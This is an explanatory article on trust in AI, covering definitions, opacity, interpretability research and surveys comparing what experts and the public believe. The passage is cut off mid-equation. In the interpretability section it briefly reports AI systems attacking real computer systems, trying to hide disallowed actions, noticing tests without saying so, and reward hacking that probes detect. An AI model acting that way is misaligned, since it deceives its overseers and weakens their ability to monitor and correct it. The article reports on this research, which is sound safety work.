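# Trust in AI systems and the gap between expert and public understanding of how they decide

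## What trust in an AI system is and where opacity comes from

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's willingness to depend on it when a failure would harm them. Banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to read scans, and people ask chatbots about their health, taxes and legal problems. Few of the people who rely on these systems can inspect how they arrive at their outputs. Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines long before these uses of AI, mostly in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and AI researchers adopted much of their vocabulary. Engineers used to write a machine's decision rules themselves, but in most current AI systems a training program derives the behaviour from data, and engineers can only partly describe what it has produced.

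### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many researchers start from a definition of trust between people. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), writing about organisations, defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another", with the expectation that the other will do something that matters, even if the first party cannot monitor or control them. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, applies this definition to AI and treats vulnerability as its key element. Letting a chatbot check a drug dose is trust in this sense, but letting a music app pick the next song hardly is, because the listener risks only a dull song.

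John Lee and Katrina See (2004) adapted the idea to automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They called it an attitude because behaviour has other causes. For example, an overworked pilot may leave the autopilot on even if they don't trust it.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, with or without trusting it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a call-centre worker who distrusts the software may have to follow its script because the employer requires it. Researchers therefore measure trust and reliance separately. Inie takes two questions from earlier work on trust scales: "Do you trust the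 machine's outputs?" for trust, and "Would you follow the machine's advice?" for reliance. The second question only records what people say they would do, so experimenters prefer to observe whether people actually follow the advice.

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system does what people depend on it to do, whatever they think of it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided *perceived* trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence is hard to apply to software because a credit model, for example, has no intentions, and a borrower can only ask about the lender's. Lee and See replaced the three with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). For AI, the review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) lists reliability, robustness and transparency among the properties that researchers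 now include.

### Calibrated and warranted trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that matches only the system's average performance can still lead to mistakes. Suppose a program that summarises contracts is right 95% of the time on short contracts and 60% of the time on long ones, and an office handles equal numbers of each. An employee who believes the program is right about three-quarters of the time is close to the true average of 77.5%, but will waste time checking summaries of short contracts and let bad summaries of long ones through. Calibrated trust has to vary with the system's reliability on each kind of task, which requires knowing where the system is reliable.

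Raees and Papangelis apply a similar standard to behaviour. They adopt a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A user who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but the definition excludes this because the user is merely complying.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds two ideas. The first is that people trust a system *to do something in particular*, which the paper calls a contract. A bank may have good reason to trust a credit model to predict defaults but none to trust it to treat men and women alike. The second is that trust can be at the right level for the wrong reason. The paper calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If someone believes a chatbot's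 medical answers because the prose is confident and tidy, their trust is unwarranted even if the answers are good, because they would have trusted bad answers written the same way just as much. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by making the system worse and seeing whether people's trust falls.

The 2023 New York court case *Mata v. Avianca* is an example of too much trust. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions that did not exist. One of them had got the decisions from ChatGPT, asked it whether they were real, and accepted its yes. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000. ChatGPT was already good at producing legal prose, so some trust was reasonable, but the lawyer extended that trust to a different contract, that the citations were true. Following a system when it is wrong is called overreliance. Raees and Papangelis trace it to complacency and to automation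 bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because it is a machine.

Underreliance means rejecting a system when it is right. It is harder to spot than too much trust, because people aren't penalized for it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students had done. Participants chose whether their pay for accuracy would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had first watched the model make mistakes chose it less often than those who had not, although it forecast better than they did. Psychologists call this form of underreliance algorithm aversion.

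### How a credit model and a language model produce an output

A lender might have a written rule to refuse anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40% of their income. An applicant can check that rule, dispute it, or pay off a credit card and apply again.

To build a learned credit model, the lender instead collects the records of, say, 200,000 past loans. Each record holds a few dozen inputs, such as income, existing debts, length of credit history and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training program then builds a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a small number to add to or subtract from the applicant's risk score. The first tree gets many of the past loans wrong, so the program builds a second to reduce those errors, a third to reduce the errors that remain, and so on for hundreds of trees. The program, not a person, selects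 the questions by trying many and keeping those that lower the error most.

Now a new applicant comes in, and the lender's computer runs her details through all the trees, 500 of them in this example. It adds up the 500 small numbers to get a score *s* and converts the score into a probability of default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

If her score is −1.9, the probability is 13%. The lender refuses her because this is above its 10% cut-off, which is the only rule in the process that a person wrote.

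The lender can print out all 500 trees and read each of their 8,000 end values (sixteen per tree), but no line of the printout corresponds to a reason for refusing the applicant, who scored −1.9. "Missed a payment last year", for example, may appear in 140 of the trees. In some it raises the risk for people with a short credit history, and in others it barely counts because the income is high. Besold and Uckelman (2018) use the same situation in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. They argue that telling a refused applicant that the algorithm output a "no" may give a reason, but explains as little as telling a child "Because I said so". On their account, an explanation has to leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way, and the printout doesn't do that for this applicant.

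A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, also turns numbers into a probability, on a far larger scale. Given the input "The capital of Australia is", the software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions in the text, so the list at "is" comes to include information about "Australia". Another part consists of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the list. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed list of numbers to the running total, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds.

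After the last layer the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

If " Canberra" scores 2.5 points higher than " Sydney", it is about twelve times as probable (e^2.5 ≈ 12.2). The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. Because of that randomness, the same question can get two different answers.

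Qwen3-32B has 32 billion weights, which are the multipliers in all these layers. They start out random. A training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more probable. Later rounds of training favour answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Nobody enters the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and no single weight holds it. Shone and Dunlap report that models store facts across many neurons. Many current products also search the web or write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces that reasoning token by token, as it does all its output, so the reasoning is not a log of the computation.

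A person can therefore fail to understand two different things. The philosophical paper *On the opacity of deep neural networks* separates opacity of inference, where one cannot tell why this input gave this output, from opacity of training, where one cannot tell why the data produced these weights. The paper also remarks that in one sense such networks are not opaque at all. As with the printout of the trees, every number is visible, but people cannot work out a reason from the numbers.

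### Burrell's three sources of opacity

A system is opaque, or a black box, when a person cannot tell why it gave a particular output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three causes, and the refused applicant can face all of them.

She meets secrecy when she asks the lender for the model and the lender refuses because competitors would copy it and applicants would learn to game it. Secrecy keeps the model from applicants, journalists and academic researchers, and often from the lender's own loan officers if the lender bought it from a vendor. The vendor's engineers can still see the model, and a court order or a disclosure law can remove the secrecy.

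Even if the lender sent her the 500 trees, she probably couldn't read them. Burrell's second cause of opacity is lack of technical knowledge, which affects judges, hospital managers and most domain experts, not only people who are bad with computers. A radiologist may know a great deal about lungs but nothing about how a training set shapes a classifier. Publishing the code doesn't help people who lack this knowledge. Burrell's remedies are education and help from people with technical training.

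If she hires a data scientist, he or she can follow every step of the arithmetic and still be unable to give her the reason in a sentence. Burrell described this last cause as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way human beings reason. The mismatch affects everyone, including the people who built the system. Burrell gave the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe an 8 as two stacked closed loops. The network does not split the task into loops and bars, and its internal units do not correspond to anything a person would think of naming.

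The lender could have avoided most of this opacity by using a traditional scorecard, which gives fixed points for each item on the application form and which anyone can read with ten minutes' help. Developers of language models have no such alternative, because nobody knows how to write a language model by hand.

### Two gaps

Because of secrecy and a lack of technical knowledge, the public and the experts who build and study AI have different mental models, or working pictures of how the system produces its outputs. The lawyer in the New York case told the court that he had assumed ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. Search engines return documents that exist, so his behaviour made sense given that assumption. An expert who understands the system as a program that chooses probable next tokens expects invented citations, because an invented case name can be just as probable as a real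 one. Inie wrote in early 2024 that most people had not yet used such systems enough to form a grounded opinion of them, and that researchers did not know what people's attitudes were based on instead.

The mismatch also leaves a gap in experts' own understanding of the machine. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes its research on the inside of models in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and opens that page by admitting that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Interpretability is the field that tries to change this. For years, its most ambitious branch aimed to explain a network completely by breaking it into parts that a person can understand, then showing how the parts combine to produce behaviour.

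Researchers first had difficulty interpreting individual neurons, which seemed to do unrelated jobs. A famous one in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack many concepts into few neurons, so they trained a second model to approximate the first in untangled form and studied that one. Cammarata, who had helped establish this view, turned against it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activity. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable.

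Such a surprising change calls for caution. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says that the percentages change with the threshold for what counts as one job. Other researchers have responded with both praise and scepticism. Qwen3-32B also has about 1.6 million neurons, so even 2% of the poles is about 65,000. In support of the essay, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, cite companion research which found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In their own tests, neurons identified harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

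Knowing what the parts of a model respond to does not fully explain why it produced a given answer, and the large laboratories are no longer waiting for a full explanation before working on safety problems. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Anthropic's team followed, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, writes that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while the need to understand models has become more pressing. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside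 the model at the time. Reading the model's written reasoning helps less than it did. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

Researchers use the tools that came out of this turn to answer narrower questions. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to detect one behaviour, here getting a high score by cheating on the measure. The Jacobian lens identifies concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment.

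*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious tool, which translates a model's internal activity into English. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other rebuilds the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention it in its output. Because the training rewards only the rebuilding and does not directly require the description to be true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with independent methods.

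Written reasoning now reveals less, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. At the end of 2026, an expert can often report that a certain concept was active inside a language model when it answered, or that a probe for cheating went off, but cannot yet list everything that led to the answer.

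## Finding out what experts and the public believe

Before a hospital uses an AI system on its patients' scans, it may want to know what those patients think of the system. It can ask for their opinions, test their knowledge with true-or-false statements, or try to draw out the mental model behind both. Pollsters mostly ask for opinions because that is easiest.

### The same questions for experts and the public

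Most polls about AI cover only the public. A paired survey asks experts the same questions, so that differences in wording cannot explain differences in the answers. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a paired survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It had no such list for experts, so it collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, looked up their email addresses, and got answers from 1,013 people who lived in the US and confirmed that they worked on AI. Pew also interviewed 30 of these experts at length.

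| Share who say that | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than to harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
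| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| They want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| They have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| They have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 53% | 62% |

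Experts and the public disagree most about work and about what AI will do for them personally. A third of the public were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts, but this explains little of the gap. Among those who were sure, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit. The public isn't always more pessimistic, since only 33% expected truck drivers to lose their jobs because of AI, compared with 62% of experts.

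Experts and the public also disagreed about how often people encounter AI. While 79% of the experts thought that people in the US interact with AI at least several times a day, only 27% of the public reported doing so.

Experts and the public have similar views on control and regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were slightly more concerned than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% vs. 66%).

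Nobody knows how well the 1,013 experts who answered Pew's survey represent the field, and Pew could not weight their answers because there is no census of AI experts. The makeup of the sample matters because 63% of the men expected AI to be good for the country, but only 36% of the women did. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, which is still almost three times the public's 17%. A correction of that size would not close the wide gaps in the table, but it might erase a difference of five points. The survey also left out engineers who build AI products but never speak at conferences.

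A German study used more questions and far fewer experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues used 71 short statements they had written about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. *AI & Society* published the study in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The public sample was 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population (the preprint's abstract has 1,110, its methods and tables 1,100). The experts were 119 academics, mostly in Germany, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and conference lists. Asked to rate their own expertise, 62 of them chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge" rather than "expert" or higher.

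Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely each was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average rating for risk was 19 and the public's was 35. For usefulness, the experts averaged 15 and the public −5. Even the experts gave slightly negative ratings on the last question, which the researchers call value, averaging −4 compared with the public's −20.

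Brauner and colleagues then fitted an equation for each group that predicts a person's value rating from the risk and the benefit they see, with all ratings rescaled to run from −1 to +1:

experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The public is more negative than the experts because it sees more risk and less benefit, not because it gives risk more weight. Benefit counts about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. But putting the public's average risk (0.347) and benefit (−0.052) into the experts' equation gives −0.20, which is also the public's actual average. Experts who saw the same risk and benefit as the public would therefore have been just as negative.

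The results for individual statements are less reliable. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so each statement was rated by about 25 experts. When ratings vary this much, an average over 25 people can easily be off by ten or fifteen points. Brauner and colleagues found that the experts' averages were more spread out than the public's and took this as a sign of more differentiated views, but some of that spread must be noise from the small samples.

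The experts and the public differed widely on a few questions. The experts thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity (−76), while the public was much less sure (−20). The public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI (+18), and the experts leaned against it (−24). Both groups thought AI was fairly likely to destroy many jobs, the experts if anything more so, but the experts rated that outcome about neutral (+3) and the public rated it clearly bad (−34).

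### American opinion in 2026

Public opinion of AI has hardly improved since Pew's paired survey. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five drew their participants at random, and in each, more people were negative about AI than positive.

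The size of the gap between negative and positive views of AI depends heavily on the answer options. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Another 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of less than two to one. A newspaper could honestly report that 9% or 34% of Americans are positive about AI, so anyone who cites such a figure should also give the answer options.

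Repeated surveys with the same answer options are a better guide to change. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to roughly half in 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026, while many more Americans began using chatbots. A third had ever used one in 2024, and about half were using them by February 2026.

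The word "AI" also means different things to different respondents. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, 7% named images and videos, and 3% named search engines. Someone thinking of *The Terminator* and someone thinking of a homework helper may both say they are "more concerned than excited", but a hospital can't learn much from either answer about how people view the AI that reads its scans.

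Questions about particular tasks are more useful. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of US adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. This fits the idea from Jacovi and colleagues that people trust a system to do something in particular. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Of the tasks it listed, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

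People are also more willing to let AI help with a decision than make it alone. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patient has a procedure first.

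Unlike the five surveys in Roser's comparison, the Rutgers survey used an online panel that people sign up for, with quotas and weighting to make it resemble the population. Roser excluded such panels because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question of its randomly recruited panel and got 3%. The exact percentages from Rutgers are therefore somewhat uncertain.

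### What people know and think they know

The Rutgers survey is still valuable because it tested knowledge as well as opinion. It found that 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When all respondents were asked which of 12 statements about AI were accurate, they scored 48% on average. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

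Whether a score of 48% is worse than chance depends on the answer options. If respondents could choose only "accurate" or "inaccurate", guessing would produce an average of 50%. Schumann reports in *Survey Highlights Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence* that the 2024 wave of the same project also offered "not sure", and that only correct answers counted towards the score. Rutgers's announcement of the 2026 results does not list the options. If they were the same, picking at random among all three would produce an average of 33%, so 48% would be better than chance. A person who honestly answered "not sure" to every question would score zero.

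A third option, "not sure", also makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose one respondent gets six statements right and answers "not sure" to the other six, while another gets six right and six wrong. Both score 50%, but the first is aware of the gaps in her knowledge, while the second holds six false beliefs, which is a greater problem for calibrated trust. Researchers who run such tests should publish the share of wrong answers alongside the average score.

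The 48 is a score and the 59 is a share of people, so the difference between them doesn't measure overconfidence. Comparing daily users with everyone else is sounder. Daily users were 27% of the sample, so the published figures imply that about 50% of everyone else claimed to understand the basics, with an average score just under 48%. Daily users were about 30 percentage points more likely to claim understanding, but scored about one point higher. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey can't rule out that confident people are more likely to take up AI.

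Polls can identify specific mistakes that a test score does not show. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database. A language model has no stored sentence to look up, as the Canberra example showed. But many chatbots now search the web before they answer and show links, so someone who has watched one do this might well choose "looks up" from a list. Even then, the model composes the answer from what the search found, and it can get the source wrong.

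People who think of an AI system as a database will expect the same answer every time, and no answer when the database has no entry. They will take a precise reference, with a name, a date and a page number, for a record that somebody entered. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* had a similar picture of ChatGPT, which he took for a super search engine.

He made a second common mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. People often assume that a chatbot looks something up to answer such a question, but unless it runs a search, it produces its "yes" the same way it produced the cases. People can make a similar mistake with a model's written reasoning, because it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

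Some misconceptions lead people to expect too little. Someone who believes that a chatbot follows a script, or can only repeat sentences from its training data, has no reason to try it on a problem nobody has written about. Other misconceptions concern what AI is or could become. In the German study, the public thought it unlikely that AI would be omniscient within ten years (−15), but the experts thought it far less likely (−55). The two groups differed by about as much on whether AI would be conscious, but that question is unsettled, so the public's view can't be called a mistake in the same way.

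### Eliciting a mental model

Like all multiple-choice questions about mechanisms, the Searchlight question gives people a ready-made theory. Many of them have probably never wondered what happens between pressing Enter and reading the answer, and they will pick whichever option sounds best. Asking people how well they understand something is no better. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) had people rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then explain in writing, step by step, how one works. People then rated their understanding lower.

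Interviews avoid suggesting answers. In *Risk Communication* (2002), Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman described an interview procedure they had used on hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The researcher first draws a diagram of what experts think influences what. The researcher then interviews perhaps 20 or 30 members of the public, starting as openly as possible ("Tell me about radon") and following up only on what each person brings up. The researcher compares each interview with the diagram and notes what is missing, wrong or new. Finally, the researcher gives a larger sample a questionnaire written in the interviewees' own words to find out how common each belief is.

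An interview about a chatbot might open with "What happens after you send your question?" If the person says the chatbot looks up the answer, the interviewer asks "Looks it up where?" without first mentioning a database, the internet or training data. Interviews like this can reveal beliefs that no expert would have thought to put in a questionnaire. But twenty interviews can't show how common a belief is, and people may invent a theory on the spot to be polite. Interviews also capture only what people can put into words.

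Jensen and colleagues (2024), cited by Brauner and colleagues, interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts and found a smaller gap between the two groups than the surveys did. Both groups said that AI systems reflect the values and biases of the people who make them, and both wanted human oversight where the stakes are high. These views concern the people behind the system, a subject on which the public may have as much to say as engineers.

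In a focus group, six to ten people discuss the subject. The hospital could use one to learn which words patients use for the scan reader, what stories they have heard about such systems, and what they would find unacceptable. A focus group is a poor way to measure what each person believed beforehand, because once a confident participant has said that the computer compares your scan with millions of others, the rest tend to build on that. A moderator can reduce this by having everyone write down or draw their own account before the discussion starts.

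A prediction task tests the mental model in use. The researcher describes a situation, asks what the system will do, and compares the answers with what it actually does. For example:

- Someone asks the same question in two separate conversations. Will the wording of the answers be identical?
- Someone asks for three court rulings on a point that no court has decided. What will the chatbot return?

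A person who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers in a database should predict identical wording and an empty result. A person who thinks it composes its answers should expect the wording to vary, and should at least allow for invented rulings. The researcher has to run each request many times to know the right answer, because the outputs vary. The researcher also has to repeat these runs after every update, because a chatbot that used to invent rulings may now search first and report that there are none.

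Prediction tasks come closest to measuring whether people know where a system will fail, which calibrated trust requires. But they reveal little about why someone expects a failure. A nurse who has used an AI scan reader for a year may know that it misses small fractures without understanding how it works. Her predictions will be good until the vendor changes the system or the hospital starts using it on children. A researcher who wants to know whether her knowledge will carry over to such changes also has to interview her.

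### Does distrust come from ignorance?

Scientists who face public distrust often assume that people would worry less if they understood more. Critics call this assumption the deficit model because it attributes distrust to a deficit of knowledge.

A classic case against it comes from sheep farmers in the north of England. In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl to the Cumbrian hills, and government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last three weeks. They had assumed the soil was clay, which locks caesium in, but much of it is peat, which lets grass keep absorbing caesium. The last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and argued that they distrusted the scientists because of how the scientists had behaved, which included ignoring what the farmers knew about their own land.

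The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI distrust it less, as the deficit model predicts. In the 2024 Rutgers survey, people with graduate degrees were more likely to score high on knowledge, and 60% of them trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 47% of all respondents. Brauner and colleagues cite two other studies in which computer science students, or people familiar with the technology, were more trusting. But they also cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of 1,330 US adults, notes that earlier research found no consistent relationship between education and attitudes to AI.

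These correlations are hard to interpret because people with graduate degrees also differ from others in income and occupation. Differences among experts are more informative. All the experts in Pew's survey work on AI, yet 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. University experts may have different values or see company conduct from a different position, and people who distrust companies may be less inclined to work for one. A difference in knowledge of AI is an unlikely explanation, both for this gap and for the 27-point gap between male and female experts on what AI will do for the country.

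Changes over time also suggest that trust depends on more than how well people understand AI. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Changes in understanding are very unlikely to explain these opposite shifts, and politics is a more plausible cause. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, and concern rose over the same period, though hearing a lot about AI is not the same as understanding it. Regular use doesn't seem to remove worry either, since 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents.

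Much of the public's concern is about how people use AI rather than how it works, so teaching people how it works would not address that concern. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies.

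The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people in March whom they would want to read a medical scan if it were *proven* that an AI tool was more accurate than a human. The question stipulated the AI's accuracy, so people didn't need to know how accurate such tools are to answer it. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 81% wanted both, and 14% still wanted only the human. The 81% is ambiguous. Critics of the deficit model could take it as evidence that people value a human's involvement for its own sake, but a patient who cares only about accuracy might also choose both, expecting two readers to catch more than one. The 14% are clearer evidence for the critics, unless those people didn't believe the premise.

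Exposure to harm may explain more of the gap than either knowledge or values. An AI researcher's salary depends on AI doing well, but a call-centre worker may lose their job if it does. In the German study, the public saw some risk in AI threatening their professional future (+15) and the experts saw little (−13), and both groups may be right about their own prospects. The calculation with the two equations fits this explanation, since the groups differed mainly in the risks and benefits they saw. It also fits the deficit model, because ignorance can lead people to misjudge risks. Brauner and colleagues suggest limited knowledge as one possible reason why the public gives more weight to risk, but they did not test it.

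Defenders of public education about AI can concede most of this and still reasonably reply that the misconceptions are real and affect what people do, whether or not they explain the general mood. In Morgan and colleagues' work on radon, some people believed that a house stays contaminated permanently once radon gets in. In fact, radon decays within days, and better ventilation solves most of the problem. People with that belief were right to worry about radon but saw no point in fixing the house.

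The belief that AI gets its answers from a database could do similar damage, because people who hold it have less reason to check those answers. At the end of May 2026, Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). More than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. No survey here connects that habit to a particular mental model, so the link is a guess.

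The critics and the defenders are partly talking about different things. The deficit model concerns people's attitude to AI in general, and the evidence for it is weak. Misconceptions matter when people rely on a particular system for a particular task, and correcting one won't necessarily make anybody more trusting. Someone who learns that a chatbot composes its citations ought to trust them less, and researchers have tested experimentally whether such knowledge changes trust. A company that pays for AI education to win the public over may be disappointed even if people learn what it teaches.

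## Deciding what trust should rest on

Someone who knows that a chatbot composes its citations still has to decide how much to trust the rest of what it writes. People who cannot inspect a system can base their trust on understanding its reasons, on a tested record of reliability, or on confidence in the people and institutions that check it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor about to give one of its doses could ask why the program chose that dose, how often its doses have been right, or who approved the program.

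### Understanding the reasons

Doctors expect to be able to question each other. If a colleague recommends an unusually high dose, a doctor can ask whether she considered the patient's weak kidneys. Her answer gives the doctor information about this patient that a success rate for patients in general doesn't include.

A model's reasons can also reveal a mistake before it harms anyone. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described several models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One, a readable set of rules, treated asthma as a sign of *low* risk because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The team decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it. Defenders of black boxes rightly reply that the prediction was correct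 for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. But the team could find this problem safely by reading the rule, while testing the network on that decision could have put asthmatic patients in danger.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that a black box can hide value judgements. A program that recommends chemotherapy may weigh extra months of life against pain in a way the patient would reject, and neither she nor her doctor could tell. Durán and Jongsma think the problem is the lack of choice rather than the opacity, and suggest that the program list several suitable treatments. That would help, but someone would still have to decide which treatments to list and in what order.

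Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can justify trust by themselves. Developers often explain a black box with a second program that reports which inputs mattered, and the doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program. This objection does not apply to models that people can read directly, like the lender's scorecard. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that the second program's explanations can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, even though they only approximate what the black box does.

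Explanations also take time. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that an explanation can fail even if both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. They model the explainer's knowledge as a network of *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*. The explainer tries one concept after another until the listener recognises one, and builds a bridge from there to whatever needs explaining. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of tries is

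E(*T*) = *N* / (*K* + 1)

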